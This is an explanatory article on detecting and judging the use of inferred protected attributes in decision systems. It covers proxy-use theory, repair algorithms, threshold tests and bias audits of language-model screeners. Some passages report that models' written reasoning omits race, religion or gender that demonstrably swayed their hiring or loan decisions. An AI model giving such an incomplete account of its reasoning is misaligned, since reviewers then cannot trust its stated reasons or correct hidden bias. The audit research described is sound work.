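# Judging flagged uses of inferred attributes: how human review is combined with automated detection

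## What does it mean to use an inferred attribute, and why is detection not a verdict?

Decision systems, such as the models that choose who sees an advertisement or gets a loan, often rely on facts about people that nobody entered. A system can infer from other data that a customer is probably pregnant, Muslim or ill, and act on that inference. Computer scientists have built software that finds where a system does this. The software cannot determine whether the practice is acceptable, because that depends on the setting, so a person or an institution has to judge what it finds. Research on how to divide this work draws on computer science, privacy theory, discrimination law and the study of organisations.

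The standard example of using an inferred attribute comes from the American retailer Target. According to Duhigg (2012), in *How Companies Learn Your Secrets*, two Target marketers asked Andrew Pole, a newly hired statistician, in 2002 whether he could tell that a customer was pregnant "even if she didn't want us to know". New parents change their shopping habits, and the marketers wanted to reach them in the second trimester, before public birth records prompted offers from other companies. Pole started with Target's baby-shower registry, where women had volunteered their due dates, and looked at how their purchases changed as the date approached. For instance, they bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester and stocked up on calcium, magnesium and zinc. Pole used purchases of about 25 products to give each shopper a pregnancy score and a rough due date. He then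 scored Target's regular female customers and identified tens of thousands who were probably pregnant. Some of them reacted badly to test mailings, so Target began printing ads for lawn mowers next to ads for diapers to make the baby ads look random.

The best-known part of the story, in which a father near Minneapolis complained about his teenage daughter's baby coupons and then learned that she was pregnant, is also the least well supported. *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?* (Piatetsky, 2014) reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who chaired the conference where Pole presented the project in 2010. Nothing links that particular mailing to the pregnancy model, and a mailing that Target had disguised should not have caught the father's attention. Target told Duhigg that almost all of his statements contained inaccuracies, but declined to identify them. The evidence for the project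 itself is stronger, since Pole had described it on stage.

### Four retailers

*Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the Target story into four cases. In its imaginary shop, prenatal vitamins and scent-free lotion are associated with pregnancy, while alcohol and camping gear are associated with not being pregnant.

- **Explicit use.** The retailer takes pregnancy status from its own pharmacy's prescription data and markets baby products accordingly. An auditor can discover this from outside by changing the pregnancy entry, leaving everything else alone, and watching the advertisement change.
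- **Inferred use.** The retailer has no pregnancy entry. It advertises to people who recently bought the vitamins or the lotion, and so reaches much the same women. An auditor with records of who received what can still see that the ads and pregnancy go together.
- **No use.** The retailer advertises to people who bought either prenatal vitamins or camping gear. One product points towards pregnancy and the other away from it, so the combination reveals nothing. The retailer could have inferred pregnancy from the same records, but its rule does not.
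- **Masked use.** The retailer picks out probable pregnancies from purchases, as in inferred use, but also sends baby ads to people who are not pregnant and who ignore advertising anyway. The extra ads cost little and hide the pattern.

To see how the masking can work in an invented example, suppose half of all shoppers look at ads, whether pregnant or not. The retailer sends baby ads to the shoppers who seem pregnant and look at ads, and to those who don't seem pregnant and don't look. Half of each group receives the ads, so receiving them has no correlation with pregnancy, but the only people who see them are those the retailer took to be pregnant.

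An auditor who only compares ads with pregnancies will therefore find nothing in either of the last two cases. To tell them apart, the auditor has to look inside the program, where the masked rule contains a step that sorts people by pregnancy and affects the outcome, and the harmless rule does not. This is why Datta and colleagues insist on access to the model's code. (Target's lawn mowers were a milder camouflage that hid the inference from the customer, but anyone with the mailing list and the scores could have seen it.) In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) apply the same four cases to a bank, race and zip codes. In their version, the masking bank also offers loans to people who have little interest in borrowing.

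A *protected information type* is an attribute whose use is off limits or restricted in a given setting, such as pregnancy in marketing or race in lending. An *inferred attribute* is something a system works out about a person from other data, whether or not it stores the result under a name. Target stored a score, whereas the retailer with the vitamins-and-lotion rule never records anyone as "pregnant". A *proxy* is a feature, or an intermediate step in a computation, that strongly predicts a protected information type. *Proxy use* requires that the proxy also influence the system's output. A *flag* is a notice that automated analysis has found a possible proxy use.

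### Why neither blindness nor a blanket ban works

One remedy, which researchers call blindness, is to remove the protected attribute from the data. Tschantz (2022) reports in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of the term's meanings, that few researchers favour it, because a learning algorithm can effectively recreate the attribute from the remaining data. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes the attribute as "redundantly encoded" in other features. The algorithm may infer it from one feature, such as a first name on a résumé, or from a combination, such as a person's browsing history.

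In one experiment, Datta and colleagues trained a model on census records of roughly 48,000 adults to predict who had a high income. They treated marital status as protected and left it out of the training data, but the model still inferred it from a field called relationship status, which recorded the same information in finer detail. Dropping that field and retraining lowered the association between the predictions and marital status. But the retrained model contained a new proxy that combined age (31 or under), sex and capital losses. Deleting those three columns as well could make the predictions less accurate, and another combination might still act as a proxy.

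Recent work on hiring shows the same thing with large language models. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for Singaporean jobs and made 4,000 variants that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. The models they tested inferred ethnicity with scores between 0.925 and 0.997, where 1 is perfect, and gender nearly as well. Across 18 models, outcomes also favoured markers associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Batista and Chintalapudi (2026) held work history, education and skills constant and found that replacing female-coded descriptive words with male-coded ones raised the models' estimates in all eight pairings of model and recruiter role.

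A model that can infer an attribute does not necessarily use it. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave every résumé the same language line, so that only community involvement, activities and interests hinted at background. Nine models still identified the intended group about 76% of the time. But when the models scored the résumés against a job, the common effect of a minority background was less than 0.13 points out of 100. As far as anyone could measure, these models, like the no-use retailer, could infer the attribute but did not use it.

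That null result is not very strong. Most of the models shortlisted every candidate, which left little room for a difference to appear, and Chen and Xiao say that such tests cannot detect faint signals. Tan and colleagues had deliberately given their candidates small weaknesses so that scores could move in either direction, and their variants also differed in declared language. So the two studies may not conflict. Together they show that whether an attribute is recoverable and whether it is used need separate tests.

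The opposite remedy, forbidding every feature that correlates with a protected attribute, would leave very few features to use. Tschantz observes that almost any two interesting variables will be somewhat correlated, and Datta and colleagues observe that, with enough inputs, one can expect to predict any protected class from them together. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a 2025 review, quotes the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst as saying that withholding the correlated variables often removes criteria that are justifiably relevant to the decision, and makes all the decisions less accurate.

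Income correlates with health, but a lender also has good reason to ask about it. Datta and colleagues trained models to target credit card advertisements, with health as the protected information type. In one model, their software flagged a condition on income (at or below $33,315) as a proxy for health, which they considered justifiable. In another, it flagged a branch that depended on the number of children in the family and gave worse results to people with more of them. They thought this use might well be inappropriate.

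In both findings, something associated with health influenced the output. The difference lay in an argument about what income and family size have to do with credit, and that argument can be challenged. Someone could reply that showing an advertisement is not lending money, and that a card company risks little by letting a poorer person see one.

### A finding, and then a judgment

A flag is a factual finding about a system, and it can be wrong. Whether the use is acceptable in its setting is a separate question, the *appropriateness judgment*. Datta and colleagues build this separation into their definition of a violation, which requires both a proxy use and a ruling against it from a "normative judgment oracle", a formal stand-in for whoever does the judging. Their theory takes the oracle's rulings as given and does not explain how anyone should reach them. Reaching them requires norms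 about the flow of information and the tests that laws set.

People can also disagree about the finding itself, because "proxy discrimination" has several competing definitions. Tschantz sorts them by the relationships they require. Some require only that a feature correlate with the protected attribute. Others require that the feature influence the decision, that decisions differ for the protected group, or that the feature be useful *because* it tracks the attribute. Only some of the definitions consider intention.

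These choices change whether particular cases count as proxy use. The masked retailer commits proxy use under Datta and colleagues' definition, but not under one that also requires unequal outcomes, because its ads reach both groups equally often. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele, which correlates with race. A model that uses the test to predict sickle-cell anaemia is using a proxy for race under a purely correlational definition, but that description seems odd because the test bears so directly on the disease.

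Definitions of a proxy also differ on which way the prediction has to run. In a gym with sex-segregated locker rooms, a person's locker number reveals their sex, but not the reverse. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions, so for them the locker number is not itself a proxy, though a program could compute one from it. Without that requirement, a whole purchase history would count as a proxy for pregnancy, and even a retailer that used it harmlessly would be at fault. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is clearly right, and doubts that the concept is much use for deciding which models to prohibit, because a precise version would be either artificially narrow or so broad that it ruled out nearly all classification. That seems a fair warning against treating a flag as an accusation, but it is a weaker objection to flags whose makers state exactly what they measured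 and let others decide what to prohibit.

Discrimination law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, which means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute, openly or through a proxy, from *disparate impact*, which means a neutral practice that burdens one group more than others without sufficient justification. A company that chooses postcodes in order to keep out an ethnic group is engaging in disparate treatment. Accidental reliance on a proxy is probably more common, according to *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (2025), and European law usually treats it as indirect discrimination, the rough counterpart of disparate impact. A flag alone proves neither kind of discrimination, because it contains no evidence of intent and, as the masked retailer shows, can occur without a visible gap between groups.

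The scope of a review also matters. *Design review* examines how a system uses data for everyone it is applied to. *Case review* examines one automated decision about one person. Laws and studies that refer to human review often mean only one of these, and doing one well is little evidence of doing the other well. For example, all four of the imaginary retailers send the baby ads to a pregnant customer who fills her prescriptions at the store, buys prenatal vitamins and reads her mail. Someone who reviews only her case sees a sensible advertisement and can't tell which retailer sent it, because proxy use is a property of the rule across a population.

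Design review, by contrast, may not show whether an inferred attribute affected a particular decision. It could establish that Target scored its customers for pregnancy, and even that the practice was wrong, without showing whether the score affected the teenager's coupons or whether she had just been put in the wrong marketing segment. Some research does look for proxies in individual decisions. For example, *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) uses logical explanations that draw on background knowledge about how attributes relate. But this relies on a different definition of using an attribute, and a finding under it is not interchangeable with a flag about the whole model.

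American credit rules contain a similar division, though it concerns how a lender decides and not how anyone reviews the result. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.6*, a statistically sound scoring system may count an applicant's age directly, provided that it treats people of 62 and over at least as favourably as younger ones. A loan officer who decides by judgment may not refuse someone for being 60, but may ask how long the applicant has until retirement and whether their income will last as long as the loan. Checking the first rule requires examining the scoring system, while the second can be checked from the applicant's file, so a lender could have a person reread every refused application and still leave the scoring system unexamined.

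## What does automated analysis find, and what does it give the reviewer?

Examining a whole scoring system requires taking it apart, and the theory of use privacy that Datta and colleagues published in 2017 gives an exact procedure for this. The theory requires a retailer's system, for example, to "simulate ignorance" of pregnancy, which means making decisions without using pregnancy or a proxy for it. It doesn't try to stop the retailer from inferring pregnancy, since a company with detailed purchase records can usually do so.

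### From a program to a witness

The procedure treats a model as a program and splits it into two parts. The first, p₁, is an intermediate computation, such as the test "did this shopper buy prenatal vitamins or scent-free lotion?" The second, p₂, is the rest of the program, with a blank where the answer to p₁ belongs. A program can be split in many places. For example, in a decision tree, a model made of nested if-then questions, the software can cut out any question or branch.

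For each cut, the software measures two things. *Association* is how closely the answer to p₁ (call it U) tracks the protected information type Z:

d(U, Z) = 1 − [H(U | Z) + H(Z | U)] / H(U, Z)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. H(U | Z) is the uncertainty about U that remains once Z is known, H(Z | U) is the reverse, and H(U, Z) is the uncertainty about the two together. The score is 1 if U and Z predict each other perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. U counts as a proxy for Z if the score is at least ε (epsilon), a threshold the analyst chooses.

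These scores can be low even when two facts usually agree. For two yes/no facts that are each true of half the population, the score is about 0.36 if they agree for 90% of people and about 0.10 if they agree for 75%.

*Influence* is how much the output depends on U:

ι(p₁, p₂) = Pr[ p₂(x, p₁(x)) ≠ p₂(x, p₁(x′)) ]

Influence is the probability that the program's decision about a randomly chosen person, x, changes when the answer to p₁ is replaced with that of another randomly chosen person, x′, and everything else stays the same. It has to reach a second threshold, δ (delta).

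A program has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* of Z if some cut reaches both thresholds. That cut, called the *witness*, gives the reviewer a particular expression, its place in the program and its two scores.

In the earlier example of the masked retailer, suppose for simplicity that each shopper buys one of the four products, that all four are equally popular, and that the buyers of vitamins or lotion are exactly the pregnant shoppers. As before, half of all shoppers look at ads, and the ads have an association of 0 with pregnancy. But the step that checks for vitamins or lotion has an association of 1. Its influence is 0.5, because a randomly chosen second shopper gives a different answer half the time, and a different answer always changes who gets the ad.

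By the same arithmetic, thresholds can also flag a harmless program. The harmless retailer advertises to buyers of vitamins or camping gear, and that rule as a whole has no association with pregnancy. But if the program checks for the two products separately, the vitamins check has an association of about 0.21 and an influence of about 0.31. The software would not flag this retailer under a strict definition that counts only perfect proxies, but it would with both thresholds at 0.1. Someone would then have to notice that including buyers of camping gear cancels out the association between vitamins and pregnancy.

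A witness *w* is a violation only if the normative judgment oracle O(*w*) returns false, meaning that the use is inappropriate.

### Why the wording of the program matters

Two programs that make the same decision about everyone can get different results from this analysis, because it works on the program's text. Datta and colleagues prove that a definition based only on behaviour would run into a contradiction. They start from four properties that seem reasonable:

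- A model that openly relies on the protected attribute uses it.
- Replacing an input with a perfect prediction of that input, computed from other data, makes no difference.
- Adding an input that the model ignores makes no difference.
- A model whose inputs are all unrelated to the attribute does not use it.

An example with two coins proves that no definition can have all four properties. X and Z are fair coins, and Y records whether they landed differently. A model that outputs whether Y differs from Z explicitly uses Z. If Y is computed from X and Z instead of being taken as an input, the model still uses Z by the second property. But the two appearances of Z cancel out, so the model just outputs X, which is independent of Z. By the fourth property, the model does not use Z.

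Examining the program's text avoids the contradiction, since the canceled step either appears there or doesn't. It also makes evasion possible. In their companion paper on discrimination, Datta and colleagues acknowledge that an intentional adversary can subvert the method.

### Detection, judgment and repair

The full procedure is a loop. The software measures each expression in the model and collects the witnesses, and the oracle rules on them. If the oracle rejects any, the software picks one and replaces an expression in or near it with a constant. In a decision tree, it might replace a branch with the answer that is most often right for the people who reach that branch. The software chooses the replacement that reduces accuracy the least while bringing the association or the influence below its threshold. It then searches the repaired model again, and the oracle rules on any witnesses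 it finds.

Datta and colleagues prove that detection is *sound* (everything it returns reaches both thresholds) and *complete* (it misses no cut that reaches them). They also prove that the loop terminates with a model in which the oracle would reject nothing. It terminates because each repair makes the program smaller, and some repair always works, since a constant can't be a proxy for anything.

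These guarantees cover less than they seem to. Completeness is relative to the definition and to the kinds of cut that the software considers, and the companion paper says outright that the definition does not capture every type of indirect discrimination. The final model may also contain proxies that the oracle approved, as well as weaker ones that fell below the thresholds and never came up for a ruling. (How to set the thresholds is itself a value judgment.)

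The software also requires the model's code, a representative sample of the population and an operator who isn't trying to evade it. The sample has to include the protected attribute, which a shop may never have recorded, so an auditor might have to infer who is pregnant to check that the shop isn't doing so. Datta and colleagues think this is justified because the auditor has a different purpose. To protect trade secrets, they would have an internal auditor or a trusted third party do the audit.

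The reviewer can catch only some of the mistakes caused by errors in the data. If the sample contains a correlation that does not exist in the real population, the software may raise a false alarm, which the oracle can dismiss. But when a real correlation is missing from the sample, the software finds no witness, so the oracle never reviews the problem. Because the software tests so many expressions, coincidences also cause false alarms. To filter these out, Datta and colleagues accept only findings that recur in data held back for checking.

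### The researchers as judges

Datta and colleagues acted as the oracle themselves in the experiments. In the census example, a hypothetical financial company was looking for customers with high incomes. The researchers ruled out using marital status because other facts bear more directly on whether someone wants or qualifies for a financial product. The proxy that appeared after retraining was built from age, sex and capital losses. Its association and influence were each about 0.1, which they described as relatively strong. They ran the repair instead of deleting three more columns, and it removed the proxy while leaving most of the tree unchanged.

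Repair doesn't always remove the thing that the reviewer objected to. In the companion paper, the protected attribute was gender, and the offending question was again about relationship status, whose possible values include "husband" and "wife". The software left this question in place and replaced a question about education further down the tree. That lowered the influence of the relationship question enough to satisfy the thresholds. A reviewer who had said "stop using this" might be surprised to find it still there. (Another approach changes the inputs and leaves the model alone: *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) adjusts features so that they carry less information about the protected attribute.)

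Datta and colleagues also reported three other case studies.

**Contraception advertising.** They trained a model on a 1987 survey of Indonesian women to predict contraceptive use and so choose whom to advertise to. The protected information type was religion, recorded as whether a woman was Muslim. The witness was a rule predicting that women under 31 with below-average education and fewer than four children would not use contraception. They found it potentially concerning that the education condition alone was more closely associated with religion than the whole rule was, and nearly as influential.

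**Student support.** The researchers used about 700 records from Portuguese schools to train a model to predict which students would struggle, so that an adviser could step in. Alcohol use was the protected attribute. The witness combined little study time (at most five hours a week) with a father's below-average education. Study time alone was more influential than the combination and nearly as closely associated with drinking. The researchers ruled the use appropriate because study time is clearly relevant to grades. They said the father's education might have been a concern if it had been the proxy, because the model would then be inferring a student's behaviour from family history.

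**Credit advertising.** The rulings on income and number of children described earlier came from this study, which used data on roughly 10,000 American families.

These judgments are all based on relevance to the purpose, but it's hard to see a consistent standard. Someone could argue that schooling bears on contraceptive use much as study time bears on grades. Perhaps the real difference between the two cases is that people object more to advertisers guessing their religion than to schools trying to help. Datta and colleagues did not apply a written test or ask anyone else to judge the same witnesses. The case studies are therefore decent evidence that a person can reason from a witness to a verdict, but they don't show that two people would reach the same one.

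The witness, the expression that the software reported, did shape the reasoning, though. In both the contraception and the student case, the first expression reported combined several conditions, and the ruling depended on which of them made it a proxy. A reviewer warned only that "this model uses a proxy for alcohol" could not have separated study time from the father's education.

The companion paper also examines the rule for promoting firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, which led to the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. The rule as a whole had an association with race of 0.044, but its separate branches for lieutenants and captains had higher scores, 0.051 and 0.060. Datta and colleagues think this difference shows what the dispute was about, but it is small, and the data cover only 118 people.

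### What the 2017 method misses

The software tests one expression at a time, though it can regroup some terms, such as those in a sum. If a model spreads an inference over many different expressions that each have a little influence, none of them may reach δ even though their combined influence is large. Searching for combinations of expressions would catch more of these cases, but the number of combinations grows very quickly.

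Even linear models have this problem, because any subset of their terms might be a proxy. To avoid testing every subset, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, turned the search into a second-order cone program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Their method also allows for an input whose use is justified as a "business necessity". Part of the judgment about appropriateness then happens before the search, so the reviewer would need to know which exemptions had already been granted.

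One could write a large neural network in the simple programming language that Datta and colleagues analysed, but the program would be prohibitively long, and the witness might be a piece of arithmetic that means nothing to a reader. The witnesses in the 2017 experiments were mostly readable because the models were small and used inputs such as age and income. For more complex models, Datta and colleagues expected reviewers to need help from interpretability research, which studies how to make the inner workings of models understandable.

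Auditors who can't break a model into its parts can still use statistical tests. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) describes one from a draft Colorado insurance regulation. The test fits two regression models, one with the protected attribute and one without, and checks whether the weight on each suspect variable changes between them. A change is evidence that the variable was standing in for the attribute. A simpler test tries to predict the attribute from the suspect variables. Success shows only that proxy discrimination is possible, since a pricing model may not use the variables that way.

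### Explaining one decision

A witness concerns the model as a whole, whereas *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* starts with the individual and uses *abductive explanations*. An abductive explanation is a set of facts about a person that guarantees the decision, whatever else might be true of them. Dropping any fact from the set would break that guarantee. To find one, the software removes facts one by one and puts back any whose absence could change the outcome.

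The running example is Yahya, a male applicant whom a model classifies as a good credit risk. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the length of his last loan, the fact that he wants to buy a car and the fact that he is single. It doesn't mention gender. But the dataset contains no single women who want a loan for a car, so the explanation can apply only to men. The framework counts this as proxy discrimination. (The regularity is an accident of one dataset, and a single woman shopping for a car would break it.)

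The framework then checks whether an equally qualified woman would get the same result. The corresponding explanation for women gives the same age, savings and loan length, but the applicant is not single. The model approves her too, so the decision about Yahya is both biased by proxy and fair.

The software's answer depends on a mapping that says which female profile is equivalent to which male one. Someone has to supply that mapping, so the software doesn't judge appropriateness by itself. A critic could reasonably ask why a single man should be compared with a woman who isn't single. The demonstration is also tiny, with ten yes/no features and a single-layer neural network. The analysis gives a reviewer a logical guarantee about one person, but doesn't indicate how many others the pattern affects.

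### Finding inferred attributes in language models

In language models, researchers have looked for the same two properties, association and influence, in the patterns of numbers that a model produces internally as it processes text, because these models have no readable list of if-then questions to break into parts.

It is easy to show that a model's internal numbers are associated with an attribute. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read the attribute from those numbers. In *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), probes identified with 100% accuracy which demographic group users had mentioned when introducing themselves, or that they had mentioned none. This is weak evidence of inference. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) argues that a probe's score means little unless one knows how well the attribute can be predicted from the input text alone. Garg revisited four influential probing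 studies, including one on users' demographics, and found that the text itself largely explained some of their results. Even a high score does not show that the model uses the information.

To test whether a model uses an inferred attribute, researchers change its internal activity and see whether its decisions change. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, averaged a model's internal activity separately over texts about Black people and texts about White people. They subtracted one average from the other to get a direction that corresponds to race. They could then move the activity to the neutral midpoint along that direction while the model assessed a candidate.

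In one experiment, Karvonen and Marks added an alumni group to anonymised résumés, from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The models favoured the candidates with ties to Black colleges, and neutralising the models' internal directions for race and gender shrank the gap. Across all the experiments, differences in interview rates ran as high as 12 percentage points, and the intervention always brought them below 2.5. The race direction's effect in the college experiment is fairly good evidence that the models inferred race and acted on it, because Karvonen and Marks had derived that direction from separate, synthetic texts. They concede, however, that college ties can also suggest prestige or region.

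They also checked whether a reviewer could have learned this by reading the models' written reasoning. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they examined 63 résumés on which the decision flipped when the demographic signal changed. The reasoning never acknowledged race or gender.

An inference can also shift something inside a model without visibly changing the output. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) identified an internal direction that represents how expert a model takes someone to be. Pushing a model along this direction changed its hiring decisions. One small model recommended 49.6% of candidates normally, 74.6% when pushed towards expertise and 24.8% when pushed away from it. Mentioning a user's race or gender also shifted the model along this direction, though the reading level of its answers hardly varied. As with masked use, a test of outputs would have found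 nothing. But the evidence that this direction influences decisions comes from deliberate pushes, and the shifts caused by mentioning race or gender may be too small to change any decision.

Tracing circuits, the chains of individual neurons that lead to an output, may provide the closest thing to direct evidence. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces how a model gets from a user's fondness for the gym and heavy weights to the words "gender = Male". The researchers had to force the model to fill in a gender field, so their circuit explains an inference, not a decision. The inference may still matter to a reviewer of a larger system. *DAIQ* (2025) points out that once a model has written down an inferred attribute, other software may store it or act on it. An analysis confined to the model would miss that use.

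All of these techniques need access to a model's internals, which outside auditors often lack. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that needs only inputs and outputs. One language model reads a small sample of inputs, such as loan applications, and proposes attributes that might sway a decision. It then writes paired versions of many applications, with the attribute more prominent in one and removed from the other. The pipeline flags an attribute if it shifts the target model's decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model's written reasoning cites it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

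Arcuschin and colleagues ran their pipeline on seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions). It found, for example, that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and that the model's reasoning seldom mentioned religion. The pipeline also identified attributes that researchers had not thought to test on these tasks, such as Spanish fluency in hiring and formal writing in loan applications. When they planted hidden biases in a model, the pipeline detected 85% of them.

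A flag of this kind comes with an attribute, the size of its effect and pairs of near-identical applications with different outcomes. This is easier to read than most other evidence, but it doesn't show where in the model the effect arises, and the rewritten applications may differ in unintended ways. Arcuschin and colleagues say that each flag is a candidate for a later audit and should not count as a finding of discrimination. They leave it to the user to separate problematic biases from legitimate criteria.

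The pipeline also discards some things a reviewer would probably want to see. It is designed to detect *unstated* influences, so it drops any attribute that a model cites often enough in its reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast received no flags in the admissions test, largely because its reasoning discussed demographics so openly. In some cases, it counted an applicant's background in their favour because the background "adds diversity value".

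## Which value judgments are made before a reviewer sees anything?

When Arcuschin and colleagues designed their pipeline to drop any attribute that a model often cites, they decided in advance that an openly stated bias was not worth flagging. All detection methods require similar choices about which attributes to protect, whom to measure, how strong a link has to be and which explanations to accept. A reviewer who receives only the flags may not know that anyone made these choices.

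### Which attributes, and in which population

The software needs a list of protected information types. Datta and colleagues suggest taking it from the laws that govern a system and from the company's own privacy policy, but they admit that a complete list is hard to get when laws and expectations are vague. The list's level of detail also matters. If a retailer lists "health" but not pregnancy, a step that picks out pregnant shoppers may have only a weak association with "health", because most people with a health condition aren't pregnant.

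The auditor also chooses which population to use. Suppose that in one region only pregnant women buy a certain lotion, while in another region everyone does. An auditor will find that the lotion is a proxy for pregnancy in the first region but not in the second. If the auditor pools data from both, the association may fall below the threshold. The right population depends on whom the audit is meant to protect, so more data won't settle the choice.

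### How strong a link counts

Datta and colleagues call the choice of ε and δ, their thresholds for association and influence, "another normative judgment". They recommend balancing privacy against usefulness and looking at the highest scores first, but they don't say where to stop.

Nirek Sharma proposes a more explicit way to set a threshold in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI-based lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. Sharma acknowledges that the paper takes a lender's point of view.

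Sharma's test examines one feature at a time. It divides the feature's values into regions, such as ten bands of income or individual countries of birth, and calculates what share of the people in each region belong to a particular group. It flags the feature if the share in any region reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the whole population, and B is the required strength of evidence. If B is 19, group members must be 19 times as likely as non-members to fall in the region.

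For a group that makes up 20% of the population, T is 3.8 / (0.8 + 3.8), or 0.826. The test therefore flags a feature if at least 82.6% of the people in some region belong to the group. For a group that makes up 3%, T is 0.57 / (0.97 + 0.57), or about 0.37.

Using a fixed cut-off instead, such as 95% for every group, would make proxies for small minorities very hard to find. For the group that makes up 3% of the population, a region could reach 95% only if members were about 614 times as likely as non-members to be in it, compared with 4.75 times for a group that makes up 80%.

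Fixing B also has a drawback. Sharma applied the test, with B at 19, to the census records that Datta and colleagues had used. It flagged birth in Ecuador as a proxy for the racial category "Other", although only 27% of the 45 people born there belonged to that category. The category was so small (0.8% of the records) that 27% was far above its threshold. One can defend either a fixed B or a fixed cut-off as fair, since the first requires a feature to reveal the same amount about every group and the second requires the same confidence in the resulting guess.

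### Averages and small pockets

Sharma's test also differs from the usual measures because it looks for the most revealing region instead of averaging over everyone. The usual measures include correlation and mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To compare the approaches, Sharma generated artificial data on 10,000 people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. In the version below, about 91% of the people in each feature's most revealing region were group members.

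| Where the feature reveals membership | Highest share found in any region | Mutual information | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradually, along its whole range | 0.89 | 0.263 | 0.62 |
| In one band near the middle | 0.86 | 0.126 | 0.02 |
| In one value that 1% of people have | 0.85 | 0.012 | 0.18 |

The test flags all three because each reaches the threshold of 0.826. Correlation almost entirely misses the band in the middle, and mutual information nearly misses the rare value. Sharma built these features to contain pockets, so the comparison shows that averages can miss pockets but not how often real features have them. The test can miss pockets too. When Sharma weakened them until they only just reached the threshold, the shares the test found averaged 0.78 and 0.74, slightly too low for a flag.

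In the census records, about 3% of people were in the category "Asian-Pacific Islander", but 97.5% of the 122 people born in China were. The test flags birth in China. Mutual information ranks it below birth in the United States because so many people were born in the United States, even though only 1% of them were in the category. On these figures, birth in China would get an association score of about 0.06 in Datta and colleagues' theory, below the 0.1 they described as relatively strong. The score is low because their measure requires prediction in both directions, and most people in the category were born outside China.

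So one method might flag birth in China for review when the other doesn't. The two-way requirement prevents many needless flags, but a model can still treat 122 people differently because of where they were born, whatever the average is.

Someone also has to decide how small a pocket can be. A single region containing everyone reveals nothing. Smaller regions catch smaller pockets but produce more false alarms, and a region containing one person always looks perfectly revealing. In the census analysis, Sharma left out birthplaces with fewer than 30 records. This sensibly guards against noise, but it removed Cambodia and Laos, which would otherwise have triggered flags.

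This test measures only what Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, 2024) call proxy capacity, meaning how well a feature can recreate a protected attribute. It doesn't measure whether the model uses the feature that way, and it can miss features that reveal a group only in combination. Weerts and colleagues warn against turning their framework into a test that clears a model of discrimination.

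### Setting the bar by what lenders already accept

Whether the test flags an attribute can depend entirely on B. Sharma presents 19 only as an illustration and uses 3 in an experiment on Californians' incomes. In that experiment, the test flagged education as a proxy for the category "some other race", which covered 11.7% of the people. Among those without a high-school diploma, the category's share was 29% on a cautious estimate, just above the threshold of 28%. With B at 19, the threshold would have been about 72%, and the test would not have flagged education for review.

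For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people involved in fair lending and found that lenders test for discrimination in widely different ways. Many lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, but, as Sharma notes, one interviewee complained that regulators still offered no "concrete, crispy, guidance" on metrics.

Sharma suggests that lenders calibrate B on features they have already reviewed and accepted. Credit scores are the main example. They differ clearly between demographic groups, but the industry agrees that using them is not disparate treatment. A lender could calculate B for credit scores and use it as a reference point, perhaps with one level for medium risk and another for high risk.

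This would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but it would also build past judgments into the test. Suppose credit scores have a B of 5, and the lender flags only features with a higher B. A record of where people buy groceries might have a B of 4 and pass without review. But lenders presumably accept credit scores, despite what they reveal about race, because they help predict repayment, and the test doesn't check whether the grocery record does too. And if accepting credit scores was a mistake, the lender would repeat it with every feature that reveals no more about race than they do.

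A lender could reduce this problem by also calculating B for features it had rejected. If some of them had a lower B than credit scores, strength of association alone could not explain its past decisions, and a reviewer would still have to consider relevance.

Another definition, which Sharma attributes to the Federal Reserve, includes relevance by counting a feature as a proxy only if the feature's link with the outcome comes entirely from its link with the group. Under this definition, a credit score that predicts missed payments among people of the same race is not a proxy, however much it reveals about race. Sharma objects that the same feature could then be a proxy in one prediction task and not in another. This variation is inconvenient for a company that wants one list of proxies, but it fits the idea that appropriateness depends on the setting.

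### When nobody has recorded race

These tests require data on who belongs to which group. As the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau explains in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014), American lenders generally can't collect this information for credit other than mortgages. The bureau therefore estimates race from surnames and addresses to check for discrimination. It tested its method on mortgage applicants, whose race lenders do record.

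The method is called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives. Suppose there are only two groups, and 60% of people with a certain surname are Black. A person with that surname lives in an area where the share of the country's White population living there is three times the share of its Black population. The weights are 0.6 × 1 for Black and 0.4 × 3 for White, so the estimated probability that this person is Black drops to one in three. A newer version also uses first names.

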